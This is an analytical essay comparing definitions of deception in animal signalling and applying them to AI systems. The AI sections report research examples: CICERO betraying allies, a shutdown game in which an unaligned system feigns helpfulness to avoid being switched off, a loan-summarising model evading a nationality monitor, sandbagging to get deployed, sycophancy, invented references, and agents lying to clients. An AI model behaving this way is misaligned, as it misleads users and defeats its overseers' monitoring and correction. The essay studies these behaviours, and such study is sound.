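Intention is useful for separating deception from mistakes. A father who wrongly thinks his son's keys are on the desk, and tells him so, gives him a false belief without deceiving him. A definition that leaves out intention needs another way to exclude such cases.

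### Benefit in place of intention

In 1986 Mitchell proposed that deception occurs when a receiver responds to a signal as if it had its usual meaning, and that meaning is false. If monkeys usually call when there is a predator, and listeners flee when they hear a call, then a call with no predator about is deceptive. But so is the call of a monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, therefore added a benefit to the signaller. By their definition, deception has three parts:

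1. The receiver registers something, Y, from the signaller.
2. It responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. X is false.

Mitchell worried that "benefit" is a human idea that observers project onto animals. Searcy and Nowicki reply that an action benefits an animal if it increases its fitness, which applies to any organism. They also think mental states hardly matter for their purposes, since a false alarm has the same effects on fitness whether or not the caller intends anything.

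The biologist Marc Hauser called deception defined without intention "functional deception", and used "intentional deception" for cases where the signaller means to cause a false belief. He also counted an animal's silence as functional deception if animals typically signal in that situation and the silent animal benefits. Searcy and Nowicki object with the example of an animal that calls when it finds more food than it can eat and keeps quiet about small finds. Its call reliably indicates a large find, and its silence about a small one breaks no convention. Their objection doesn't cover an animal that stays silent about a large find.

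Adding a benefit doesn't fully separate deception from error. Suppose the monkey that mistook a bush for a leopard happens to be sitting beside the bananas, and gets them when the others run. Its mistake meets all three parts of Searcy and Nowicki's definition and so counts as deception, though the same mistake would not count if the monkey had gained nothing. The definition doesn't require that the benefit help to explain why the animal gives false signals.

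### Skyrms's measure of misinformation

The philosopher Brian Skyrms wanted a theory that would also cover bacteria and other senders without minds. Skyrms (2008), in a draft of *Signals*, measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities of the possible states. The information in favour of a state is

log₂ (probability of the state given the signal ÷ probability of the state beforehand)

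The information a signal carries about a state is positive if the signal makes the state more probable and negative if it makes the state less probable. In *Signals* (2010), Skyrms says a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises that of another state. Such a signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense. Skyrms measures gains and losses against what each party would have got if the receiver had known the actual state.

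The earlier alarm-call example shows how this works, in the version with 10 true and 20 false alarms over 100 occasions. Suppose the false alarms come from hungry monkeys, the only ones that gain from them, and listeners can't tell which monkeys are hungry.

| | Predator | No predator |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before a call | 10% | 90% |
| Probability after a call | 33% | 67% |
| Information in the call | +1.74 bits | −0.43 bits |

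As before, fleeing lowers a listener's payoff by 2. Suppose the fruit it leaves behind is worth 3 to the caller. When there is no predator, a call makes that state less probable, and the caller gains 3 while the listener loses 2. Both would have got 0 if the listener had known the truth, so the false alarm is deception. The listener needn't have a false belief, because "no predator" is still the more likely state after a call.

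Listeners still gain on average by fleeing from every call, so the call is an honest signal even though two-thirds of its uses are deceptive. Both can be true because we judge a signal's honesty across all its uses but judge deception one use at a time. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, expect signals at evolutionary equilibrium to be reliable on average, which leaves room for some deception.

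### When a gain is only an accident

Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits its sender, but they think he is wrong about the details of both conditions.

Their example about benefit involves two equally common kinds of female, land-living and amphibious. A male takes a female to dry land, to the water or to a beach to mate. An amphibious female gains 4 on dry land, 0 in the water and 12 on the beach, while the male gains 0, 10 and 6. Land females give one signal twice as often as amphibious females do, and males who receive it choose dry land. The signal lowers the probability that a female is amphibious from 1/2 to 1/3, even when an amphibious female gives it. She then gains 4 instead of the 0 she would get in the water, and the male gains 0 instead of 10, so Skyrms would call this deception.

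But the female could do better with another signal. Both kinds of female give it equally often, so the male learns nothing from it, chooses the beach, and she gains 12. The misleading signal earns her less than her average payoff of 4.5, so selection would make it rarer. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the misleading signal might be a mere mistake. They count a signal as deceptive only if the sender's benefit explains why the signal persists or spreads, for example because it is part of an equilibrium.

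### Mimics and half-truths

Fallis and Lewis object to Skyrms's definition of misinformation with the example of a ball hidden under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find it empty. The probability that the ball is under the first cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the same happens for the second. One of these two possibilities is false, so by Skyrms's definition you have received misinformation, although you have only learned something true. They call a signal misleading only if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall.

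This has the odd result that a mimic's signal can stop being deceptive once its victims adapt to it. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* works through a similar case with invented numbers. A male enters a patch of forest that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. While only mates flash, a flash makes him certain of a mate. The first predator to copy the flash clearly misleads him, because it lowers the probability he gives to a predator from 1/6 to 0. Once males have adapted to the mimics, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A predator's flash then doubles the probability he gives to the actual state and rules out an empty patch, just as the empty cup ruled out one location.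 Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash is then sneaky but no longer deceptive.

By the same reasoning, the harmless butterfly stops deceiving birds once they have adapted. A bird that sees warning colours then learns that the butterfly is either poisonous or a mimic, which is true.

Whether a signal counts as misleading, however, depends on how finely one divides the states. A bird deciding whether to attack only needs to know whether the butterfly is poisonous or harmless. With only these two states, a mimic's colours lower the probability of the true one, "harmless", and so mislead. A finer division makes the false alarm informative. If "no predator" is split according to whether the caller is hungry, the call raises the probability of the true state, "no predator, hungry caller", from 20% to 67%.

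Searcy and Nowicki judge a signal's reliability by what the receiver benefits from knowing, which suggests a way to choose. Knowing that a caller is hungry helps a listener only to detect lies, so the false alarm still counts as deceptive. This test doesn't settle the firefly case, because a male has good reason to distinguish a predator from an empty patch. Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett propose taking a signal's meaning from the cases where sender and receiver have a common interest. The flash then means "mate", and is false when it comes from a predator. Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, also offer a new account of what signals mean, under which mimics mislead.

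Half-truths raise a related problem. In another of Fallis and Lewis's examples, a third of females live on land, a third are amphibious and a third live in water. When a male mates with a land or amphibious female on the beach, she gains 10 and he gains 8. If he knew which kind she was, he would choose dry land for a land female and the water for an amphibious one, and he would gain 10 and she would gain 2. Suppose both kinds use the same signal and males respond by choosing the beach. By Skyrms's definition, an amphibious female deceives the male because her signal raises the probability of "land" from 1/3 to 1/2. For Fallis and Lewis, she has only told him part of the truth, because her signal only rules out "aquatic".

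If land females give one signal seven times in nine and amphibious females give it twice in nine, an amphibious female's signal still truthfully rules out "aquatic", but it lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9. Fallis and Lewis call this deception. Searcy and Nowicki's definition seems to exclude it, because the male still goes to the beach, which isn't the best response to a land female.

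### Function in place of benefit

*Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) defines deception without reference to benefits. Under this definition, something is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation, or to prevent another animal from acquiring some piece of information, and it performs that function. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump blood because that is why animals have them. The definition covers both lies, which get their function from the speaker's intention, and a mimic's wings, which get theirs from natural selection.

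The definition also covers deception without signals. The sea dragon, an Australian fish, looks like seaweed. Its appearance isn't a signal in the biologists' sense, because its predators did not evolve a response to seaweed-like fish.

Under this definition, the lucky monkey that mistook a bush for a leopard isn't deceiving anyone. Its call misled the others, but monkeys call at apparent leopards because such calls often warn of real ones. But if mistakes near food kept benefiting the callers, monkeys that readily mistook bushes for leopards would leave more offspring. Their descendants would be jumpy near food because jumpiness misleads others, so their false alarms would be deception even if every caller were really frightened.

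Under Artiga and Paternotte's definition, whether a signal is deceptive depends on its evolutionary history. They compare a sudden mutation that makes many animals misuse a signal to a collective error, because selection hasn't yet favoured the misuse for its effect. Searcy and Nowicki's definition needs no such history, so the first firefly to copy another's flash and catch a male counts as a deceiver.

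Artiga and Paternotte argue that recent selection is enough to give a deceptive trait a function, in reply to the objection that receivers adapt too quickly for any such trait to acquire one. Some male scorpionflies imitate females to get the insects that courting males offer, and the imitation is clearly an adaptation even though it never spreads to every male.

Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, extends the idea to people. He calls behaviour deceptive if its function is to mislead, and deceitful if the person intends it to mislead. Deceptive behaviour normally benefits the deceiver by misleading others, but a particular act doesn't have to. For example, a hog-nosed snake that plays dead to deter predators also deceives a passing animal that would never have eaten it.

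Krstić gives the example of women in Renaissance Venice who used the plant belladonna to widen their pupils. Pupils widen with sexual arousal, which may be why men find large ones attractive. The women couldn't have known this and only wanted to look beautiful, so Krstić concludes that they deceived men without intending to.

This requires that men responded because the women seemed aroused, and that the practice lasted because of that response rather than, say, fashion. Krstić gives a plausible case for the first and much less evidence for the second. He also points out that other theories of animal deception would classify his examples the same way. But those theories all leave out intention, so someone who thinks human deception requires intention has little reason to apply them to people. Such a person could accept everything Krstić reports about the women and still say that they misled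 men without deceiving them.

### The same cases under each definition

The table assumes that selection has favoured the false alarm, the silence and the half-truth because of their effects on receivers.

| Case | Traditional | Searcy and Nowicki | Skyrms | Fallis and Lewis | Artiga and Paternotte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless butterfly in warning colours | No | Yes | Yes | No, but yes in their later paper | Yes |
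| False alarm, where listeners gain on average | If intended | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silence about a large food find | If intended | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Half-truth that points to the wrong kind of female | If intended | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistaken alarm that happens to pay | No | Yes | Only if systematic | Only if selection favours it | Only if selection favoured it |

Hauser's definition of functional deception classifies cases the same way as Searcy and Nowicki's, except that it counts silence as deception. It is unclear whether Searcy and Nowicki's definition covers silence, because it requires the receiver to register something, and a monkey eating quietly out of sight may give the others nothing to register. Skyrms's measure can treat silence as another signal. If monkeys find a lot of food half the time and call at four out of five finds, silence raises the probability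 of "no food" from 50% to 83%, so a silent finder misleads the others.

In the capuchins' hybrid equilibrium, a caller gains exactly as much from a false alarm as it loses by calling. Read strictly, a definition that requires the sender to benefit would not count this as deception. Fallis and Lewis avoid this result because a signal's place in an equilibrium is enough to explain why it persists.

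Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2011 that a use of a signal is deceptive if receivers would stop responding to the signal if that use became more common. This fits the alarm example, in which listeners stop gaining from calls once false alarms rise from 20 to 40 per 100 occasions. Gregory McWhirter instead requires the sender to use the signal differently from the rest of the population, so a false alarm isn't deceptive if every monkey lies equally often. Fallis and Lewis reject both proposals because neither counts the misleading half-truth as deceptive. Males would still do best to choose the beach if every amphibious female always gave the land females' signal, so the half-truth doesn't meet Godfrey-Smith's condition. It doesn't meet McWhirter's when the whole population uses the signal in the same way. Yet the signal misleads males and benefits the females that give it.

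### Must the receiver lose?

Skyrms's definition of deception requires a loss to the receiver, and Fallis and Lewis report that Hauser's does too. One reason for this requirement is that receivers evolve skepticism only if being misled harms them. Another is that field biologists often identify deception by looking for an animal that loses from a false signal. Skyrms doubted that it mattered much whether a definition required a loss.

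It is not obvious what the male's loss should be measured against. When land and amphibious females share a signal, he gets 8 instead of the 10 he would get if he knew which type he had met. But if females gave no signals at all, his best strategy would be always to choose the water, which would average 6.7. With the shared signal he averages 8.7, and the females' average rises from 4 to 10. Both sexes gain from signalling, yet by Skyrms's standard the males are victims of deception. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez objects more generally that functional theories such as Skyrms's class some fully cooperative signalling as deceptive.

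If a definition of deception required receivers to lose on average by responding to a signal, it would exclude almost all stable signalling, because receivers would usually evolve to ignore such a signal. A definition that requires a loss therefore has to mean a loss on the particular occasion.

Fallis and Lewis argue that deception need not harm the receiver. A white lie told to spare someone embarrassment, for example, is still deception. They also argue that the receiver's loss doesn't help to explain why a misleading signal persists. The sender's benefit does, so it can replace intention in the traditional definition.

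Artiga and Paternotte would also drop the requirement that the sender benefit. They imagine a monkey that spots a new kind of predator and gives the alarm for a different one. The others flee in a way that doesn't quite suit the danger but is better than staying, while the caller draws the predator's attention. They call this altruistic deception, though they know of no case in nature. The example isn't a strong objection to Fallis and Lewis, because they count a benefit to the sender's genes, including copies in its relatives, as a benefit to the sender.

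The evidence against requiring a loss is better, because it includes real animals. A predator that overlooks an insect disguised as a twig loses nothing if other prey is plentiful. Artiga and Paternotte also cite Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp deterred Nikkie from attacking again, it worked as deception. Nobody knows whether Nikkie lost anything by holding back, and a biologist who required a loss would have to find out before calling the limp deceptive.

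## Do these definitions fit artificial agents?

Biological definitions of deception refer to what a sender gains and how a receiver responds, and some also refer to how the behaviour evolved. An AI system doesn't eat or breed, so anyone applying these definitions to one has to decide what each term means for it.

### How Searcy and Nowicki's definition entered AI

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) discusses AI systems that act only by producing text, and cases where such a system deceives a person although nobody intended it to. It defines deception without requiring intention because it is hard to say whether these systems intend anything.

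Kenton and colleagues adopted Searcy and Nowicki's definition, including its requirement that the receiver's response benefit the signaller, but extended it to include cases where the receiver registers the withholding of a signal. They say Searcy and Nowicki left silence out because biologists had mostly called it deceptive in cooperative situations, whereas most studies of animal signals concern rivals and mates. But people want AI systems to cooperate with them. Suppose a program that checks a company's accounts scores a point for every month without a reported problem, and it doesn't mention a missing payment. The managers carry on as if the accounts were in order and the program scores its point, so its silence is deceptive under this definition.

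This works because the managers expect the program to report problems. If they didn't, its silence would break no convention, just as Searcy and Nowicki's animal breaks none when it keeps quiet about small food finds. Whether a program's silence is deceptive therefore depends partly on what its developers tell users to expect.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in order to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. One of their examples is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England it would defend the North Sea, and then told Germany it was ready to attack.

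Park and colleagues' definition is broader than Kenton and colleagues' because it doesn't require the receiver's response to benefit the sender. For example, some language models repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis, because they learned to imitate text containing it. Park and colleagues count this as deception, but under Kenton and colleagues' definition it is an error unless the model benefits when readers believe it.

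Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, describe deception as an exchange over time. At time t, a signaller sends a signal Yₜ, and the receiver forms a belief Xₜ and takes an action Aₜ. The signal is deceptive if:

1. Aₜ brings the signaller an actual or potential gain.
2. Aₜ is a rational response to Xₜ.
3. Xₜ conflicts with what the signaller believes, even if Xₜ happens to be true.

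Chen and colleagues present this as a definition that doesn't depend on mental states, but the third condition refers to the signaller's belief. A harmless butterfly has no beliefs about how it tastes, so its warning colours could never count as deceptive. They also define "sustained deception", in which a series of signals keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth to the signaller's advantage. This definition refers to the receiver's beliefs rather than the signaller's, so it could cover the butterfly.

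### Definitions that restore intention

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) begins with a definition that mentions neither beliefs nor intentions. In its shutdown game, an AI system is equally likely to share a human's goals or not, and only the system knows which. The system chooses whether to help people, and the human then chooses whether to shut it down. The system gains 1 for doing what it prefers and loses 1 for doing the opposite. It also gains 10 for staying on and loses 10 for being shut down.

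If the human shuts down systems that don't help, an unaligned system scores 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing to help and −1 + 10 = 9 by helping. Both kinds of system therefore help, and the human shuts down neither. The unaligned system has an incentive to deceive because the human would decide differently if they could see which kind it is, and it can influence the decision only while they can't.

In another example from Ward and colleagues, a system reports on a diamond in a vault and earns its reward by giving accurate coordinates that the human can't interpret. The human has to guess whether the diamond is still there. Ward and colleagues say the system has an incentive to deceive, as a side effect of pursuing accuracy. Kenton and colleagues' definition would exclude this case, because the system gains nothing from the human's guess.

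Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, then added intention to the definition. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intends to bring about the other's decision, the other believes the claim, the claim is false, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. This excludes a tennis umpire who honestly misjudges a ball. They define belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knows the claim is true and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. It intends an effect if that effect was its reason for acting, so it would have acted differently had the effect already been in place.

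The test for intention can apply to an evolving population even when it doesn't apply to any individual in it. In Noble's simulations, a caller inherited its strategy and couldn't choose another. But selection removed calling from populations whose listeners responded to everything, because those listeners already gave the response that calling would have produced.

*A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) combines a minimal definition with a set of dimensions for comparing how different models deceive. Under the minimal definition, a system can deceive if it can cause false beliefs, or prevent true ones, through behaviour that occurs because this effect serves its goals. Berger, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, points out that Dung treats a goal as a useful way to explain or predict behaviour, and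 that this goal needn't directly affect how the system selects its actions, even though the definition sounds like it requires intention.

Berger's own definition of strategic deception requires more. The deceiver must have a state that works like a desire for the other agent to believe something false, and another that works like a belief that its behaviour will achieve this. Berger thinks that animals and language models can have such states, and that even thermostats have very limited ones.

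### Benefit, belief, history and error

Most of these definitions use some of the same conditions, which mean different things for different agents:

| Condition | Evolved agent | Reinforcement learner | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the sender | More offspring | More reward | Better training scores, or success at a goal acquired in training |
| Receiver's belief | An inherited response that would suit a true signal | A learned response, or a human opponent's belief | Usually a user's belief |
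| History that gives the behaviour its function | Selection over generations | Rewards over many trials | Imitating human text, then often training on people's ratings |
| What separates deception from error | The signal spread because it misled | Training strengthened the signal because it misled | Disputed |

Kenton and colleagues think benefit is easier to identify in AI than in biology, because engineers choose a system's training objective and can measure it. This works well for a poker program that wins chips by bluffing, but less well for a language model. A language model first learns to predict the next word in existing text. Readers' responses don't affect its score at this stage, so misleading them can't raise it. If developers then train the model on people's ratings, an answer that fools a rater benefits the model.

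After training, a user's response doesn't affect the model's score unless developers use the conversation for more training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that benefit could instead mean success at an objective the system acquired during training. Researchers would infer that objective from how the system behaves in unfamiliar situations. But this is about as hard as inferring an intention, which their definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

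Evolved receivers may have responses but no beliefs, and Searcy and Nowicki's definition requires only responses. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test attributes beliefs to such receivers, with some odd results. In their war game, 90% of armies are strong, and weak armies defend their positions just as strong ones do, because an enemy would attack an army that retreated. The enemy never attacks, so by their test it believes that every army is strong. But since all armies defend, seeing one defend leaves the chance that it is weak at 10%, so by Skyrms's measure the weak army gives no misinformation. Ward and colleagues accept that treating belief as all-or-nothing may be less precise than using a continuous measure.

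Chatbot users have beliefs in the ordinary sense. It is less clear what, if anything, an automatic scoring rule believes, although Chen and colleagues allow one to be the receiver. They mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent scored highly by repeatedly hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The scoring rule correctly awarded points for the targets the boat hit. Developers who looked only at the score might have formed a false belief, so they are better candidates for the receiver.

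Under Artiga and Paternotte's definition, a behaviour is deceptive if it exists because it misleads. Training can produce such behaviour, as natural selection can. Suppose raters give a chatbot 0.4 points for admitting that it doesn't know something. They give an answer with an invented reference 0.7 points if they don't check the reference and −0.5 if they do. The chatbot's first invented references are errors. But as long as raters check fewer than one in four, invented references score better on average than admitting ignorance, so training makes them more common. They then have the function of misleading, just as monkeys' jumpiness near food would if it spread by driving others off.

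A language model repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because many people have written it down, not because it misled anyone. Under a functional definition, the model is therefore passing on an error rather than deceiving.

A newly invented lie may have no history of being rewarded. Park and colleagues describe how GPT-4, a language model, got a person to solve a test meant to keep out robots by claiming to have a vision impairment. If nothing in its training had rewarded such claims, Artiga and Paternotte's definition would cover this lie only if the model intended to mislead. Searcy and Nowicki's definition would cover it if the person's help counted as a benefit to the model.

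Kenton and colleagues separate deception from error by asking whether the sender benefits, which classifies a lucky mistake as deception. Chen and colleagues propose three tests for deciding when false output, or "hallucination", amounts to deception:

- It becomes more likely the more the system gains from it.
- It recurs reliably in similar situations.
- It measurably changes what the receiver believes and does, to the system's advantage.

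These tests include an invented reference that training has reinforced, but not one that happens to please a single user. They can also include a sincere mistake. Suppose raters reward a confident but wrong medical explanation, and the model comes to rely on it everywhere, including when it plans treatments. The explanation could pass all three tests, but the model acts as though it were true, so the model is not deceiving anyone under Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition. Chen and colleagues' own third condition would also exclude the explanation.

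### Reflexes and plans

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that functional definitions group together behaviours that a detector may need to distinguish. They adapt levels of deception that Mitchell described for animals in 1986:

- In passive deception, an agent misleads others just by being what it is, like a stick insect.
- In conditioned deception, something triggers a misleading response, as when an opossum plays dead. An AI example is a model that developers have trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice.
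- In complex deception, an agent acts because of the effect it expects on another's state of mind. A poker player who bluffs does this, and so would an AI system that did badly on a test because it had worked out that this would get it deployed.

Mitchell separated innate from learned responses, but Smith and colleagues see no obvious equivalent for a language model, so they merge the two.

It can be hard to tell a conditioned response from a plan. A dog that wants to play in the garden may whine at the door to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or just because it has learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it whines anyway, it is probably following a habit.

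They describe a similar puzzle with a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which then decided on them. Training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which the monitor missed. The model may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may just have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly.

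The difference matters for detection because researchers need correctly labelled examples to evaluate a detector, and conditioned responses and planned deceptions may have little in common inside a model. If a test labels 80 conditioned responses and 20 planned deceptions all as deception, a detector that catches only the conditioned responses scores 80%. One that catches only the planned deceptions scores 20%, although it is the only one of the two that would be useful against a system that schemes.

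Smith and colleagues also doubt that many existing examples are deception. In one test of honesty, a model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described the agent's posture and gaze, as if it were writing fiction. A real user who set up this scene would not be misled, so there may be no deceived receiver under any of these definitions. In another test, a user said that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help build a biological weapon. Gemma, a smaller Google model, often chose a wrong answer and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which would undermine any attempt to deceive the user.

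Applying a definition that restores intention requires establishing what a model believes and wants, which Smith and colleagues argue is harder than it is with animals. A biologist can assume that a monkey wants food and infer its beliefs from what it does. Nobody knows which goals, if any, to attribute to a language model, and its apparent beliefs change with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. A chatbot also shows little behaviour apart from what it says, whereas researchers might be able to check whether the actions of a system that can take them contradict its claims.

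They accept that a detector developed on conditioned responses might work on plans, but say that nobody can check this without clear examples of strategic deception. Their reason for setting conditioned deception aside, that developers can usually measure it and correct it with further training, is less convincing. This is plausible for flattery, but the loan model's training penalised only what the monitor detected, so it could favour summaries that the monitor missed even if the model had no plan to evade it.

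### Choosing a definition for a purpose

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that Park and colleagues' definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model produced a misleading output. A regulator who wants to protect users from false beliefs can use that definition without deciding whether chatbots have intentions. Someone building a detector for scheming needs a definition that depends on what the system is trying to do, such as Berger's or Ward and colleagues' (2023). Dung's dimensions are meant for comparing models that deceive in different ways.

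Kenton and colleagues' definition is most useful to people who train models, because they can try to stop rewarding responses that depend on someone being misled, even if they can't eliminate every error. In the invented-reference example, raters could do this by checking more than a quarter of the references.

Ward and colleagues' 2022 definition suits anyone who needs strong guarantees, for example about a system that controls weapons, because it counts misleading side effects as deception and even covers a system that blocks a report it hasn't read. Definitions based on the sender's beliefs give weaker guarantees because, as Ward and colleagues note, a system could count as honest under such a definition and still deceive people by manipulating its own beliefs.

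## Does unintended deception matter for AI safety?

A harmless butterfly can mislead birds all its life without planning to, and an AI system trained on people's reactions might mislead its users in much the same way. The case for treating this as a safety problem runs as follows:

1. Selection on receivers' responses can produce misleading signals without any intention to mislead.
2. Some ways of training AI systems reward receivers' responses.
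3. A false belief harms the person who holds it, whether or not anyone meant to cause it.
4. So unintended deception by AI systems is a safety problem.

Simulated and living populations provide good evidence that deceptive signals can spread without any intent to deceive. Ackley and Littman's information parasites and the mimics in Avida spread because of how their signals affected receivers, and neither could have intended anything. It is less obvious that the same thing happens when developers train an AI system.

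### Is training enough like selection?

Someone could accept all the simulation results on signalling and still doubt that they apply to a chatbot. AI systems don't breed, and developers choose what to reward, whereas nobody chose the payoffs that wasps and hoverflies face.

But the first premise requires only a process in which signals that get the right response become more common, and some training works this way. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes several answers to the same request, an audience picks the one it prefers, and developers train the model to write more answers like the winner. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers contain a pleasing falsehood, and that such an answer beats an honest one in 60% of pairwise comparisons. If each new version of the model reproduces the mixture of winners, the share of answers with falsehoods rises to about 6% after one round and 25% after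 ten. The share would fall if falsehoods won only 40% of comparisons, and neither result depends on the model's aims.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities. El and Zou trained the models on the messages that most of this audience preferred, and in one version also trained them to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then looked for problems in the messages. These are the results for the version with comments:

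| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

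Nine of the ten rates rose, and El and Zou report that such problems appeared even when they told the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small, though. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, so Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to about 13.

It is also unclear whether the false claims spread because they worked. The trained Llama won about 56% of sales contests against its untrained version, a gain of 5.9 percentage points, but only 2.6% of its pitches misrepresented the product. Even if every one of those pitches had turned a loss into a win, they would explain less than half of the gain. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but that test measured how persuasive the pitches were, not whether anyone believed something false. The best evidence that false claims helped comes from Qwen's social media posts, where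 disinformation almost tripled while the model gained 7.5 points against its untrained version, but Llama's disinformation fell on the same task.

There is more evidence for the second premise. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and scores the chatbot's answers in their place. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if people prefer answers that accept their assumptions, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and training then increases agreement with false assumptions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that larger models flatter users more, and attributes this to their greater ability to infer what a user believes.

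So developers do choose the payoffs, but a developer who rewards whatever people prefer has largely left that choice to the people being misled. The objection is right that developers can change their minds and withdraw an update, and natural selection has no equivalent. OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering, which *Position* (2026) treats as a sign that such flattery isn't a rare accident.

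### Receivers that don't evolve

Animals stop responding when too many signals are false, which limits lying. Human raters and users don't evolve alongside a chatbot, so this part of the theory doesn't apply directly.

A reward model that stays fixed while the chatbot trains probably makes deception easier, because it can't learn to discount misleading answers. An answer that wrongly gets a high score once will get it every time. The closest parallel is the version of Noble's simulation with slowly mutating receivers, in which selfish signals evolved.

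People can adapt to a trained chatbot far faster than evolving receivers adapt to signallers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who decided that its flattery was manipulative and began using it only for practical tasks. But they have to notice the problem first, and agreement is pleasant and rarely prompts anyone to check. One user in the study wrote that lonely people come to accept the flattery. A company might also lose little from users' skepticism if fewer people leave than stay because they enjoy the conversation. Many users in the study suspected that the flattery was a business decision, in which case people at the company intended it, though the chatbot did not.

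### Agents that mislead without instructions

If competition selects for misleading signals, AI agents that compete with each other should become more deceptive. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, claim to have found this, and describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy.

In one study, two agents bid for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. In one scenario, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs at least 21 days and the other needs at least $6,500, so each has something to hide. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who compares their statements with the facts. After a session, one bidder reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions. Six models took part, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions didn't mention lying, GPT-5's win rate rose from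 6% to 48% after the revision, and the share of its turns with a false claim rose from 64% to 78%.

These results don't show evolutionary stability. Testing for that would require a population of deceptive bidders and a few honest ones who might do better. This experiment had only two bidders, with no invader and no copying of successful bidders. Only one of the two revised its instructions, and only once.

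It is also hard to say that deception emerged, because the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 98% of sessions before any revision. Their starting win rates are puzzling too, since the client had to name one of the two bidders as the winner, yet in the one-round contests the first bidder won about 6% of the time on average and the second about 3%.

Ying and colleagues also compared bidders that they guided towards honesty or deception, using three models and ten scenarios. Gemini won every contract after guidance towards honesty. Deceptive strategies transferred better to nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won every time with them, while Qwen won 67% of the time after guidance towards honesty. But the bidders' basic instructions in this part of the study allowed them to misrepresent themselves, and Gemini and Kimi still made false claims in about 40% of turns after guidance towards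 honesty. The study therefore compared more deceptive bidders with less deceptive ones, which is weak evidence of how an honest bidder would do. It does show that models often make false claims to a client who can't check them, and that one round of learning from wins and losses doesn't stop them.

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, studied a game in which twenty agents, all running GPT-5 mini, built up industry and armies, could attack a neighbour each turn, and used up a common stock of natural resources. If the stock ran out, everyone lost. In most runs, agents also announced whom, if anyone, they would attack on the next turn. Across about 18,700 announcements, 44% didn't match the agent's next action when nothing in its instructions permitted lying, compared with 65% when the instructions allowed it.

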